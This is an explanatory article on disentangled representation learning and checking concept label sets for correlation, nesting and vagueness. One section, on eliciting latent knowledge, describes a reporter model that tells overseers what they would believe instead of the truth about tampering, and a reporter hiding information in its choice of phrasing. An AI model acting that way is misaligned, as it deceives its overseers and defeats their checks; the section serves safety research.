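# Correlated, nested and vague human concepts in disentangled representation learning

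## What it means to give each human concept its own latent variable

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to describe each input with a short list of internal numbers, called latent variables or latents. Each latent should change with one property of the input and be unaffected by the rest. The properties that vary across the data and help to produce it are called factors of variation. Much of the field's early work used pictures of simple objects, whose factors a programmer can vary one at a time. A more ambitious aim is to have one latent for each concept that people use, such as "bird", "animal" or "large". Those concepts rarely vary one at a time, since most birds fly and every dog is an animal. Some are also vague, such as "large", which has no exact threshold.

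### Encoders, decoders and factors

Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-drawn pictures, is an easy case. Each picture contains one object in a room. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists six factors for it: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour, and the viewing angle. An encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into numbers called latents, say ten of them. A decoder is a second network that turns latents back into a picture. If the latents are disentangled, one of them changes with the object's colour but not with the wall's. Someone who wants the same room with a red object can overwrite that latent and run the decoder.

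Most of the early work used the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced. For a picture $x$, its encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latents $z$, in practice a mean and a variance for each latent, and its decoder produces a distribution $p(x|z)$ over pictures. Training maximises, averaged over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

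The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It pulls the latents towards a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian with independent components. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) show in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the second term, averaged over the data, equals $I(x;z) + D_{KL}(q(z)\|p(z))$. The $I(x;z)$ part limits how much information the latents carry about the picture, and the other part pushes the overall distribution of the latents, $q(z)$, towards the independent prior. The β-VAE multiplies the whole second term by a number β greater than 1, which strengthens both effects.

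For a formal definition, write $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ for the true factors and consider the map from $c$ to the latents $z$. Its Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives $\partial z_i/\partial c_j$, in other words how far latent $i$ moves when factor $j$ moves a little. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, call a representation disentangled if this table is diagonal up to a permutation: every row and every column has exactly one non-zero entry. Take two factors of a person's picture, foot length and body height. The latents $z_1 = 3\,c_2$ and $z_2 = c_1$ are disentangled, since order and scale do not matter. The latents $z_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $z_2 = c_1 - c_2$ are entangled. They contain all the same information, but each of them moves with both factors. (A yes-or-no factor has no derivative, and there the definition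 has to speak of flipping the factor instead.)

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a looser definition, in which each latent need only respond to a single factor. They point out that such a latent could still scramble the factor's values. A person watching a scrambled latent for size, for example, could not tell whether the object was growing or shrinking. They therefore also require the latent to rise or fall steadily, on average, with its factor. Träuble and colleagues assume a smooth map with a smooth inverse, which already rules out scrambling when the factor has a continuous range.

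### Independence, and why it stood in for separateness

Factors are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions, $p(c_1, \dots, c_n) = \prod_i p(c_i)$. Träuble and colleagues, like most people in this field, call factors correlated whenever this equation fails. This usage is broader than the standard correlation coefficient, which measures only linear relationships and can be zero even when one variable completely determines the other.

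Mutual information measures the dependence in bits:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent. If two yes-or-no concepts each apply to half of the pictures and agree on 80% of them, knowing one gives about 0.28 bits of information about the other, out of a possible 1. Conditional mutual information, $I(A;B|C)$, is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$ when a third variable $C$ is known. For example, foot length and body height depend on each other partly through age, and that part of the dependence disappears among people of the same age.

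The Jacobian definition of disentanglement does not require the factors to be independent, because it describes the map from factors to latents, and independence is a property of the data. Marconato and colleagues make the same distinction in causal terms. Two factors with a common cause are correlated, but forcing one to a new value does not change the other.

Researchers who wanted separate latents spent years enforcing independent ones, partly because of an idea older than machine learning. Barlow (1961), a physiologist, considered three hypotheses about what the relay stations between the senses and the brain are for. They might detect "passwords" that matter to the animal, filter messages on instruction from elsewhere in the nervous system, or recode a highly redundant input (one whose parts largely predict each other) into signals with less repetition. Taken to its limit, the third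 hypothesis leads to a code in which each detector's activity is statistically independent of every other's.

Engineers developed a similar idea in independent component analysis, which tries to recover source signals from recordings that mix them. It assumes that the sources are independent. Comon showed in 1994 that when the mixture is linear, independent non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering. Wang and colleagues trace the early disentanglement methods back to this tradition, and the informal definition that most of those methods follow, from Bengio and colleagues, includes the word "independent".

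Independence also had a practical advantage, which probably mattered more. Researchers can estimate it from the latents alone, without labels or knowledge of the factors. Träuble and colleagues note that in the field's popular image datasets, including Shapes3D, the factors are perfectly independent of one another. On such data, correct latents must also be independent, so dependence between latents shows that something is wrong. However, independent latents can still be wrong, and once the factors themselves are correlated, dependence between latents no longer shows an error.

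In *Unsupervised Learning* (1989), Barlow argued that redundancy in sensory messages supplies the knowledge that goes into the brain's maps and models of the world. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he judged that the original hypothesis was right about the importance of redundancy but put too much weight on compression. Correlations between concepts also carry useful knowledge, such as the fact that birds mostly fly. A model with fully independent latents for "bird" and "flies" cannot represent that fact in the distribution of those latents.

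### The impossibility theorem and the turn to labels

Independence does not pick out the right latents, even when the data's true factors are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any latents $z$ with two or more components and a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. The new latents are therefore also independent of each other, although each one mixes all the old ones.

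Suppose $z_1$ is object size and $z_2$ is wall colour, and both are drawn from independent standard Gaussians. Plotted together, the samples form a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree rotation to $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will generate the same pictures from $u$ as the original decoder generates from $z$. But $u_1$ is an equal mix of size and colour, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures, however many there are, whether a model has learned $z$ or $u$. Locatello and colleagues stress that the result does not depend on this roundness and also holds, for example, for uniform distributions.

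The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so real data may still have structure that a well-chosen architecture or training method can exploit. The same authors looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths for each method, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a lucky run with bad settings often scored higher than an unlucky run with good ones.

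They also found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other quantities computed from unlabelled data showed no clear relation to the scores. The settings that did best on one data set matched or beat a random choice on a different data set in only 59.3% of trials, where a coin toss would give about half. The penalties did make latents *sampled* from the encoder's distribution less correlated, but the encoder's *means*, which people normally use as the representation, generally grew more correlated as the penalty rose.

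These results come from small models and toy pictures, but the theorem holds at any size. It pushed the field towards training with extra information. By 2021 Träuble and colleagues were treating some such information as a requirement, whether labels, known groupings of the pictures, or pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors. They also proved that when factors are correlated, a VAE's independent prior favours entangled latents over disentangled ones. An early example with labels is *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (2018), in which a person sorts objects on a table while naming their properties. The names come in groups, such as colours or sizes, and a VAE trains with one added classifier per group. Each classifier can read only one latent, which forces that group's information into a known latent. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict named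 concepts and then compute their answer from those, apply the same idea to ordinary prediction tasks.

Learning human concepts would require labels even if the theorem were false. A method that recovered every factor perfectly would still return unnamed numbers, and a person would need labelled examples to find out which factor each number represented. The factors also might not match the concepts people use. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind observer, who cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that help cause the image. Most people don't understand the biology that ripens an apple and instead use the concept "red", which, according to Marconato and colleagues, plays no causal part in how the apple looks. Useful concepts also vary from person to person, since "intraepithelial" helps a doctor but means nothing to most patients.

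*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) goes further and questions whether a single privileged set of true factors exists. It instead counts a latent as meaningful insofar as changing it produces predictable, repeatable changes in what one observes. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) takes a more practical approach and tries to recover only the concepts that someone has chosen, leaving the rest of the latent space unresolved. That seems the right target for naming latents, but the formal definition above then applies with human concepts in place of $c$, and there is no guarantee that human concepts behave like factors.

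### Why an overseer would want named latents

Interpretability is one motive for giving each human concept its own latent variable. A more specific motive comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that a model may hold information its overseers need but cannot read. The standard statement of this worry is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

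Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system uses a learned predictor to choose how to operate the vault's machinery. The predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show, and human overseers approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video also looks good for some plans that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. The overseers would like to read the variable that represents it.

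An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues observe that two quite different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's variables, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers wherever the labels are correct, and the human simulator scores better if a labeller makes a mistake. They give different answers in the cases that matter, where the tampering would fool a person.

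Direct translation is difficult because the predictor's variables need not match ours. A person might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. That mismatch is harmless, since a short program can convert one description into the other. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal quantities don't correspond to any abstraction a person would recognise. ARC therefore called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues try to rule out the human simulator by penalising complexity, computing time and inconsistent answers. They describe a way each penalty could fail, although they thought some of those failures were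 far from certain.

One proposed remedy is to prevent the mismatch by forcing the model's variables to be ones that people have names for. In *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human ontology*, a prize-winning entry, the reporter sees the observations and answers questions in ordinary language, and the predictor receives only those answers. If the reporter were a human simulator, its answers would leave out what the model has worked out beyond human understanding, and the predictions would be worse. Training should therefore favour the direct translator.

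The entry lists two weaknesses. Passing everything through human terms may make the model worse at its job, and the answers may carry information that no person would notice. A comment on the proposal explains that the reporter could encode this information in its choice of phrasing, or in its choice of answer wherever a human would be unsure. Vague concepts give it many such choices. Christiano and colleagues had avoided vague concepts by limiting their problem to clear-cut cases of things like tampering.

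A latent trained on concept labels also has the ambiguity between the two reporters. The labels are human judgements, so a latent that fits the labels for "the diamond is in the room" may track either whether the diamond is there or whether the labeller would think it is, regardless of what the latent is named.

### Four demands in one phrase

The claim that a model has "one latent per concept" may involve any of four requirements. Here $c_i$ is the true label of concept $i$ and $z_i$ is its latent.

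1. *Prediction*: $z_i$ predicts the concept, so that one can tell from $z_i$ alone whether, or how far, the concept applies.
2. *Purity*: $z_i$ carries nothing else. Once one knows the true label, the latent gives no further information about the input, or $I(z_i; x \,|\, c_i) = 0$. Any excess is leakage.
3. *Separate control*: one can set $z_i$ to a new value, leave the other latents fixed, and decode an input in which concept $i$ has changed and the other concepts have not.
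4. *Independence*: $z_i$ is statistically independent of the other latents.

The Jacobian definition covers purity, separate control, and prediction up to an unknown order and scale, but it does not require independence. Three cases show how a representation can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

| | Exact latents for foot length and body height | 45-degree mixtures of two independent Gaussian factors | Exact yes-or-no latents for "dog" and "animal" |
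|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | met | only roughly | met |
| Purity | met | not met | met |
| Separate control | met, if the decoder can handle rare combinations | not met | not met |
| Independence | not met | met | not met |

Prediction is the requirement people usually test, by comparing the latents with concept labels, but it is weaker than it looks. Marconato and colleagues describe a test with small white shapes on a black background. The encoder trains with full labels for shape and size on pictures where the position never varies. The test then varies the position and uses only the "shape" and "size" latents to predict whether the shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. If the predictions are better than chance, position has leaked into latents that should not encode it, and measuring accuracy on shape and size would not detect this leak.

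A latent for foot length is pure if, once one knows the true foot length, it gives no further information about other concepts, such as body height. Purity needs this condition because foot length is correlated with height, so even a perfect latent for foot length gives a good deal of information about height. Requiring it to give none would mean requiring it to be independent of height, which is possible only if the latent loses some of the information about foot length.

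Latents that predict correlated concepts exactly also cannot be independent. If $z_i$ determines $c_i$ and $z_j$ determines $c_j$, then $I(z_i;z_j) \geq I(c_i;c_j)$, because processing two variables separately cannot increase the information they share. For the two concepts that agree on 80% of pictures, perfectly predictive latents must share at least 0.28 bits. It is hard to see why anyone who had named the latents would choose independence over exact prediction.

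Separate control of "dog" and "animal" fails for a different reason. A tall person with small feet is unusual, but a decoder can draw one. No picture can show a dog that is not an animal, so training cannot teach the decoder a correct output for the setting "dog: yes, animal: no". With "large", the problem arises earlier, at prediction, because a borderline case may have no true label $c_i$ for the latent to predict.

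## Checking a concept set for correlation, overlap and nesting

Some dependences between concepts disappear when one collects different pictures. Others hold in every picture that anyone could take or draw. It is worth finding out which is which before training a model with one latent per concept. The check needs only the concept labels, and it has four steps:

1. Write down what each label means, and count how often each combination of labels occurs.
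2. For every pair of concepts, compute the correlation and the mutual information.
3. List the combinations that never occur. Some are implications, where one concept is nested inside another ("every bird is an animal"), and some are exclusions ("nothing is both a bird and a dog").
4. For each dependence, ask whether a picture could exist that breaks it. If one could, ask whether the dependence comes from how the world works or only from how someone chose the pictures.

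### A worked example with 1,000 pictures

Take a collection of 1,000 pictures with yes-or-no labels for five concepts: animal, bird, dog, flies and large. "Flies" means able to fly, so a perched eagle counts. The pictures show birds, dogs and vehicles in these numbers:

| | Large, flies | Small, flies | Large, does not fly | Small, does not fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20 | 340 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
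| Dogs | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Vehicles | 15 | 5 | 165 | 15 | 200 |
| Total | 35 | 345 | 385 | 235 | 1,000 |

The five yes-or-no labels "animal", "bird", "dog", "flies" and "large" have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, but half are impossible by definition, because every bird and every dog is an animal and nothing is both a bird and a dog. A picture can show a bird, a dog, some other animal or no animal, and each of these four cases can go with any of the four settings of "flies" and "large". Of these 16 possible combinations, only 10 occur: four for birds, two for dogs and four for vehicles. The missing six are the two for flying dogs, large and small, and the four for other animals, such as cats and bats, which none of the pictures show.

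For two yes-or-no labels, let $n_{11}$ be the number of pictures with both, $n_{00}$ the number with neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

For "bird" and "flies" the four counts are 360, 580, 40 and 20, which gives $r \approx 0.87$. The mutual information is about 0.64 bits, so learning whether something flies removes about two thirds of the initial 0.97 bits of uncertainty about "bird". Zero correlation guarantees independence for a pair of yes-or-no labels, but not for graded ones. Mutual information is still useful because it also works for concepts with many values and for whole groups of concepts.

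| Pair | Correlation | Shared bits | Combination that never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, flies | 0.87 | 0.64 | |
| bird, dog | −0.67 | 0.42 | bird and dog |
| dog, flies | −0.64 | 0.39 | dog and flies |
| bird, large | −0.53 | 0.23 | |
| flies, large | −0.52 | 0.22 | |
| animal, large | −0.49 | 0.18 | |
| animal, bird | 0.41 | 0.17 | bird but not animal |
| animal, dog | 0.41 | 0.17 | dog but not animal |
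| animal, flies | 0.29 | 0.07 | |
| dog, large | 0.13 | 0.01 | |

### Could a picture break the dependence?

"No dog is a bird" and "no dog flies" look the same in the counts because both are zeros. But an illustrator can draw a flying dog, which would deserve both the "dog" and "flies" labels, while nobody can draw a dog that is a bird. If a creature had a dog's head and a bird's body, people would just disagree about which word to use. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) made the same distinction in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, where they wrote that some combinations of attributes are rare and that others "logically cannot or empirically do not occur".

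A dependence is *accidental* if it comes from the choice of pictures, *causal* if a process in the world produces it and would produce it again in a new collection, and *definitional* if it follows from what the words mean.

"Bird" and "flies" are causally dependent, since most birds have the wings and light build that flight requires. A dependence is also causal when two factors share a common cause, as foot length and body height both depend on age. The dependence between "animal" and "large" is mostly accidental. Large objects happen to make up 90% of the vehicles and 30% of the animals, but adding elephants and toy cars would weaken the dependence or even reverse it.

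"Flies" and "large" are dependent partly because of a causal link, since weight makes flight harder, and partly because the collection contains many large dogs and lorries. Conditional mutual information helps to separate these two sources. Conditioning on whether a picture shows a bird, a dog or a vehicle reduces the mutual information between "flies" and "large" from 0.22 bits to 0.04, so most of the dependence comes from the mix of kinds in the collection.

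The strength of a dependence between two concepts doesn't show whether it is a correlation or follows from their definitions. "Bird" and "flies" share more information than any other pair in the table, but 60 pictures break the pattern, 40 of flightless birds and 20 of flying vehicles. "Animal" and "bird" share only 0.17 bits, even though no picture could show a bird that isn't an animal. If someone deleted the vehicles, every remaining picture would show an animal, and the mutual information between "animal" and "bird" would drop to zero, though every bird would still be an animal. Listing definitional links therefore requires thinking about what the words mean as well as counting.

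An empty cell is weak evidence that a combination is impossible, even in a fairly large sample. If one dog in 134 could fly, a random sample of 400 dogs would contain no flying dog about 5% of the time.

The picture test also depends on how annotators used the labels. Rosch and colleagues left "animal" out of their experiments because English speakers commonly use it to mean "mammal". An annotator with that habit would label a sparrow as a bird but not as an animal. Another might label a china dog as a dog but not as an animal. These apparent counterexamples to a definitional link arise because the annotators and the person running the check meant different things by the same word. That person then has to correct the labels or give up the link.

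"Large" causes a similar problem. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch notes that a piano is large for a piece of furniture but small next to a building. If annotators judged each vehicle against other vehicles and each dog against other dogs, much of the correlation between "animal" and "large" would probably disappear, even though the pictures stayed the same.

The three kinds of dependence need different remedies. Collecting more varied pictures, or giving the existing exceptions more weight, removes an accidental dependence. Weakening a causal dependence requires finding or drawing unusual cases, such as ostriches. No new pictures can remove a definitional dependence, so it limits which latents can vary freely.

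### Links among three or more concepts

A table of pairs can miss what several concepts reveal together. "Bird" gives 0.17 bits of information about "animal", and so does "dog". Together they give all 0.72 bits needed to determine "animal", because every animal in the collection is a bird or a dog. A model trained on these pictures could compute "animal" from the other two labels and learn nothing else about animals. This link is accidental, and adding one picture of a cat would break it.

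Definitional links can also involve many concepts at once. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built an artificial test for concept bottleneck models from pictures of Sudoku boards. It has 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column and 3×3 block is right, meaning that it contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. For any row and any column, all four combinations of right and wrong are possible, so checking such pairs finds nothing impossible. But a link among all 18 row and column concepts makes it impossible for exactly one row to be wrong when every column is right. If all nine columns are right, each digit appears nine times on the board. Eight right rows use eight of those appearances, so the last row must also contain each digit once.

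Nobody can inspect every group of 18 concepts in a large set. A practical substitute is to train a simple predictor for each concept from the labels of all the others, and to look closely at any concept predicted almost perfectly. This would easily find the "animal" link but might well miss the Sudoku rule, which is another reason to think about the concepts' meanings first.

### Why human concepts come in clusters

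The invented example has strong dependences by design, but psychologists have argued that human concepts are bound to have them too, because people form concepts by noticing which attributes occur together.

Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Rosch and colleagues used this example to argue against the view that the world is a continuum which each language divides up arbitrarily. They said that view would be reasonable only if every attribute were equally likely to occur with every other. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, list flying, having wings, eating worms and building nests as attributes that tend to accompany a beak. On this account, a useful category groups things that share many attributes, so a person who hears its name can predict a lot about the object.

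This also explains why some levels of a hierarchy are more useful than others. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects named at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They kept the attributes that at least six of the 20 students in a group had listed, and seven judges then corrected the lists. No attribute was common to all furniture. Items at the level of "chair" had 7.0 common attributes on average, and items at the level of "kitchen chair" had only 7.8. For vehicles, the numbers at the three levels were 1, 11.7 and 16.8. They called the middle level, which added most of the common attributes, the basic level.

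Birds were an exception. The experimenters had expected "eagle" and "sparrow" to be basic, but "bird" already had 14 common attributes, and the narrower categories had only 16. The students lived in a city and probably knew little about different birds. More knowledge can move the basic level to narrower categories. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list many attributes that distinguished types of airplane. A concept set for experts may therefore have different correlations from one for everyone else, even if the pictures are the same.

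Corter and Gluck (1992) turned the usefulness of a category into a number, which they called category utility. For a category $c$ it is

$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_f \big[P(f|c)^2 - P(f)^2\big],$$

where the sum runs over the values $f$ of the attributes one wants to predict. It measures how much better a person can guess those values after hearing the category's name, multiplied by how common the category is. They used this measure successfully to predict the basic level in both natural and artificial hierarchies. In the 1,000 pictures, with "flies", "does not fly", "large" and "small" as the values to predict, "bird" scores 0.24, "dog" scores 0.18 and "animal" scores only 0.03. "Bird" scores well precisely because it is correlated with both flying and size. If people keep words that have high scores, anyone who puts such words into a concept set together with the attributes they predict should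 expect strong dependence.

The argument suits names for kinds of thing, such as "bird" or "chair", better than it suits attributes such as "large". Elephants, lorries and pianos are all large but have little else in common, so people are unlikely to have formed the concept by noticing a cluster. The concepts in a set of attributes alone may therefore be much less dependent on one another than those in a set that mixes attributes with kinds.

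Even within the clusters, most attributes are not strongly related. For *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts*, McRae (1992) asked 300 people to list properties of 190 things. "Flies" and "has feathers" shared 42.5% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.65), but only 10.9% of property pairs for natural kinds and 5.8% for artefacts were significantly correlated. These correlations were calculated across types of thing, so the ostrich and the eagle count once each. In a collection of photographs, the correlation depends on how many pictures there are of each, so these figures can't replace a count of one's own labels.

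It is less clear how far people use these correlations when they think. McRae reports that correlated properties did not improve Malt and Smith's (1984) predictions of people's typicality judgements beyond what the individual properties already predicted. His own results gave more support to the idea that people use correlations. In one experiment, people had to confirm that an object had some property, such as that deer or ducks are hunted by people. "Hunted by people" is strongly correlated with other properties of deer, such as having antlers, but only weakly with those of ducks. On average, people took 820 milliseconds to confirm a property when the correlations were strong and 912 milliseconds when they were weak, with error rates of 4.3% and 13.0% respectively.

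A second experiment by McRae measured how much faster people responded to a word such as "hawk" after seeing a similar one, such as "eagle". For natural kinds, shared pairs of correlated properties explained about 21% of the variation in this speed-up that individual properties did not explain, but for artefacts they explained almost none. Overall, the evidence suggests that people know many of the correlations but don't use them in every task.

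People also know about correlations inside a single category. Medin and Shoben (1988) found that people generally consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Category vs. Object Knowledge in Category-based Induction*, describe a tension between predicting from the category ("birds fly") and predicting from an object's own features (objects above a certain size tend not to fly). The two predictions conflict for a large bird. In the 1,000 pictures, 90% of birds fly, but only half of the large ones do. An annotator who cannot tell from a picture whether a large bird flies, and assumes that it does because it is a bird, will often be wrong.

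Annotators may make this mistake regularly. Rosch and colleagues observed that people can exaggerate a correlation and treat what is true of most members of a category as true of them all. The labels would then show a stronger correlation than the pictures do. If the check finds a very strong correlation, it is worth rechecking the labels on a sample of the pictures, particularly the kinds where exceptions are likely.

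Rosch also later raised a problem of circularity in her own theory, which had at first treated attributes as existing in the world, where people notice that they occur together. Some of the attributes her participants listed make sense only to someone who already has the category. Picking out the "seat" of a chair requires knowing what a chair is, and calling a piano "large" assumes a comparison with other furniture. People may therefore partly define attributes to fit their categories, which weakens the claim that correlations in the world explain the categories. This matters less for the check, because the labels will be dependent whether the attributes or the categories came first.

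Two concepts can be hard to separate in ways that counting labels cannot reveal. Garner, an experimental psychologist, called two dimensions integral when people cannot easily attend to one and ignore the other. Hue and brightness are a standard example, because irrelevant changes in one slow people down when they sort colour patches by the other. Even if hue and brightness are independent in a collection, everyday colour words still mix them. "Brown" roughly means dark orange, so a latent trained on that label would have to respond to both hue and brightness.

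### Dependence in widely used label sets

Most tests of concept bottleneck models use the same few data sets. Skirzyński and colleagues examined 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB-200, a set of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. Another 21 used CelebA, which has 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces with 40 labelled traits.

CelebA has 780 pairs of concepts and CUB has 48,516, too many to check by eye. If all the pairs in CUB were independent, a significance test with a 1% threshold would still flag about 485 of them, so the size of a dependence is a better guide than its significance. Missing combinations are even less informative. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no concepts have about 1.1 trillion conceivable combinations, more than five million for every picture in the dataset, so nearly all of them must be absent even if all are possible.

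Many of CUB's attributes are alternative values of one property, such as bill shape, and these mostly exclude one another. A common way of preparing the data makes the attributes much more dependent. Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, found the individual labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, keeping 112 attributes. Every picture of a species then has the same labels, so the 200 species allow at most 200 combinations of attributes. Real birds of one species differ in plumage with age and sex, so this dependence comes from how the labels were prepared.

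Missing labels can also create false dependence. Skirzyński and colleagues note that CUB's annotators could mark an attribute as "not visible". Converting those marks to "no" means that whenever a branch hides a bird's belly, all the labels for the belly's colour and pattern become "no". Leaving such pictures out of the counts for those attributes avoids this.

In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with sex. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) counted 24,267 blond people in the 162,770 training pictures, of whom only 1,387 were men. About 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. The correlation between "male" and "blond" is about −0.31, and their mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The link is not definitional, since blond men exist, and fashion and the choice of celebrities probably account for much of it. Hair colour in CelebA is a counterexample to the suggestion in Sinha and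 Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) that concept bottleneck models may be justified in assuming independent concepts when the concepts are plainly visible, such as colours.

The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image classifiers, gives each picture only one of 1,000 classes. Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that more than a fifth of the pictures they studied contained objects from more than one class. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set, allowing several labels per picture, and ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They also pointed out classes that are almost impossible to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

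Some ImageNet classes are nested in ordinary English but labelled as alternatives, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". Because each picture has a single label, every picture labelled "assault rifle" counts as not showing a rifle. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the correlation between the two labels would be about −0.001. Someone who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the two concepts are practically independent, even though every assault rifle is a rifle.

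## Checking a concept set for vagueness

The 1,000-picture example classes every object as large or not large. Annotators would agree about a lorry or a sparrow, but many would hesitate over a medium-sized dog, and measuring it might not help them decide. Training a latent on labels for "large" requires a value for that dog, and the right value depends on why the annotators hesitate.

### Borderline cases and the heap

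Philosophers usually call a concept vague if it has borderline cases. A borderline case is something to which the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for a person who knows all the facts. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* is a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Doubt can also come from ignorance. People judging by eye may be unsure whether a boy is obese, but weighing and measuring him may settle the question. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible investigation could settle it.

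Borderline cases lead to an ancient puzzle called the sorites, after the Greek word for "heap". For "large" it goes like this:

1. An object 100 cm long is large.
2. If an object is large, so is an object one millimetre shorter.
3. Therefore, after 999 applications of step 2, an object 1 mm long is large.

Step 2 is plausible because a millimetre seems too little to matter. But an annotator who labels the first object in the series "large" and the last "not large" must switch labels between two neighbouring objects. Yes-or-no labels for such a series therefore contain a sharp boundary, whether or not the concept has one.

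### Three accounts of the boundary

Suppose three annotators call an object large if it is longer than 50, 60 and 70 cm respectively. An object 62 cm long gets two votes out of three, a score of 0.67. Whether 0.67 is the correct target for a latent depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that "large" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. The 62 cm object is then either large or not, so the correct target is 1 or 0, and 0.67 can only be an estimate of the probability that the target is 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Williamson thinks that speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary, but that nobody can know all those dispositions or how they fix the boundary. The annotators' votes are then evidence about the boundary, though no number of votes would reveal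 it exactly. Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic and solves the sorites by making step 2 false at one particular millimetre, which even its supporters admit is hard to believe.

On Fine's account, supervaluationism, the meaning of "large" leaves the boundary open, so many precise boundaries are admissible. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the admissible boundaries run from 50 to 70 cm, the 62 cm object has no correct label, and training should leave its label out. Training can still enforce whatever holds on every admissible boundary, for instance that a 65 cm object is large if a 62 cm object is. One odd consequence of the account is that "There is a length at which objects stop being large" is true, because it is true on every admissible boundary, even though it is not true of any particular length that objects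 stop being large there. Critics also ask where the admissible range ends, since "borderline" seems to have borderline cases too.

Zadeh's fuzzy sets allow an object to belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Of these accounts, this is the only one in which an intermediate number can describe the object itself rather than just summarize people's opinions. It also offers an explanation of the sorites, in which each application of step 2 is very nearly true and the small errors add up. But it is hard to say why the degree should be 0.67 and not 0.66. Sainsbury objected to replacing one artificial line with infinitely many, on the grounds that one does "not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that more lines can give a better approximation, just as polygons with more sides get closer to a circle.

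| Length of object | Sharp but unknown boundary | Admissible boundaries from 50 to 70 cm | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 cm | 0 or 1, but nobody knows which | no correct value | something in between, perhaps 0.67 |
| 80 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accounts agree about clear cases, so their disagreement matters only if a fair number of pictures are borderline, which is worth estimating first. A collection of lorries and sparrows has no borderline cases of "large", so yes-or-no labels would work.

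### Why degrees combine badly

Under the usual rules of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not A" is one minus the degree of A, and the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees. If an object is large to degree 0.5, it is also not large to degree 0.5, so "large and not large" gets 0.5, although most people would expect a contradiction to get 0.

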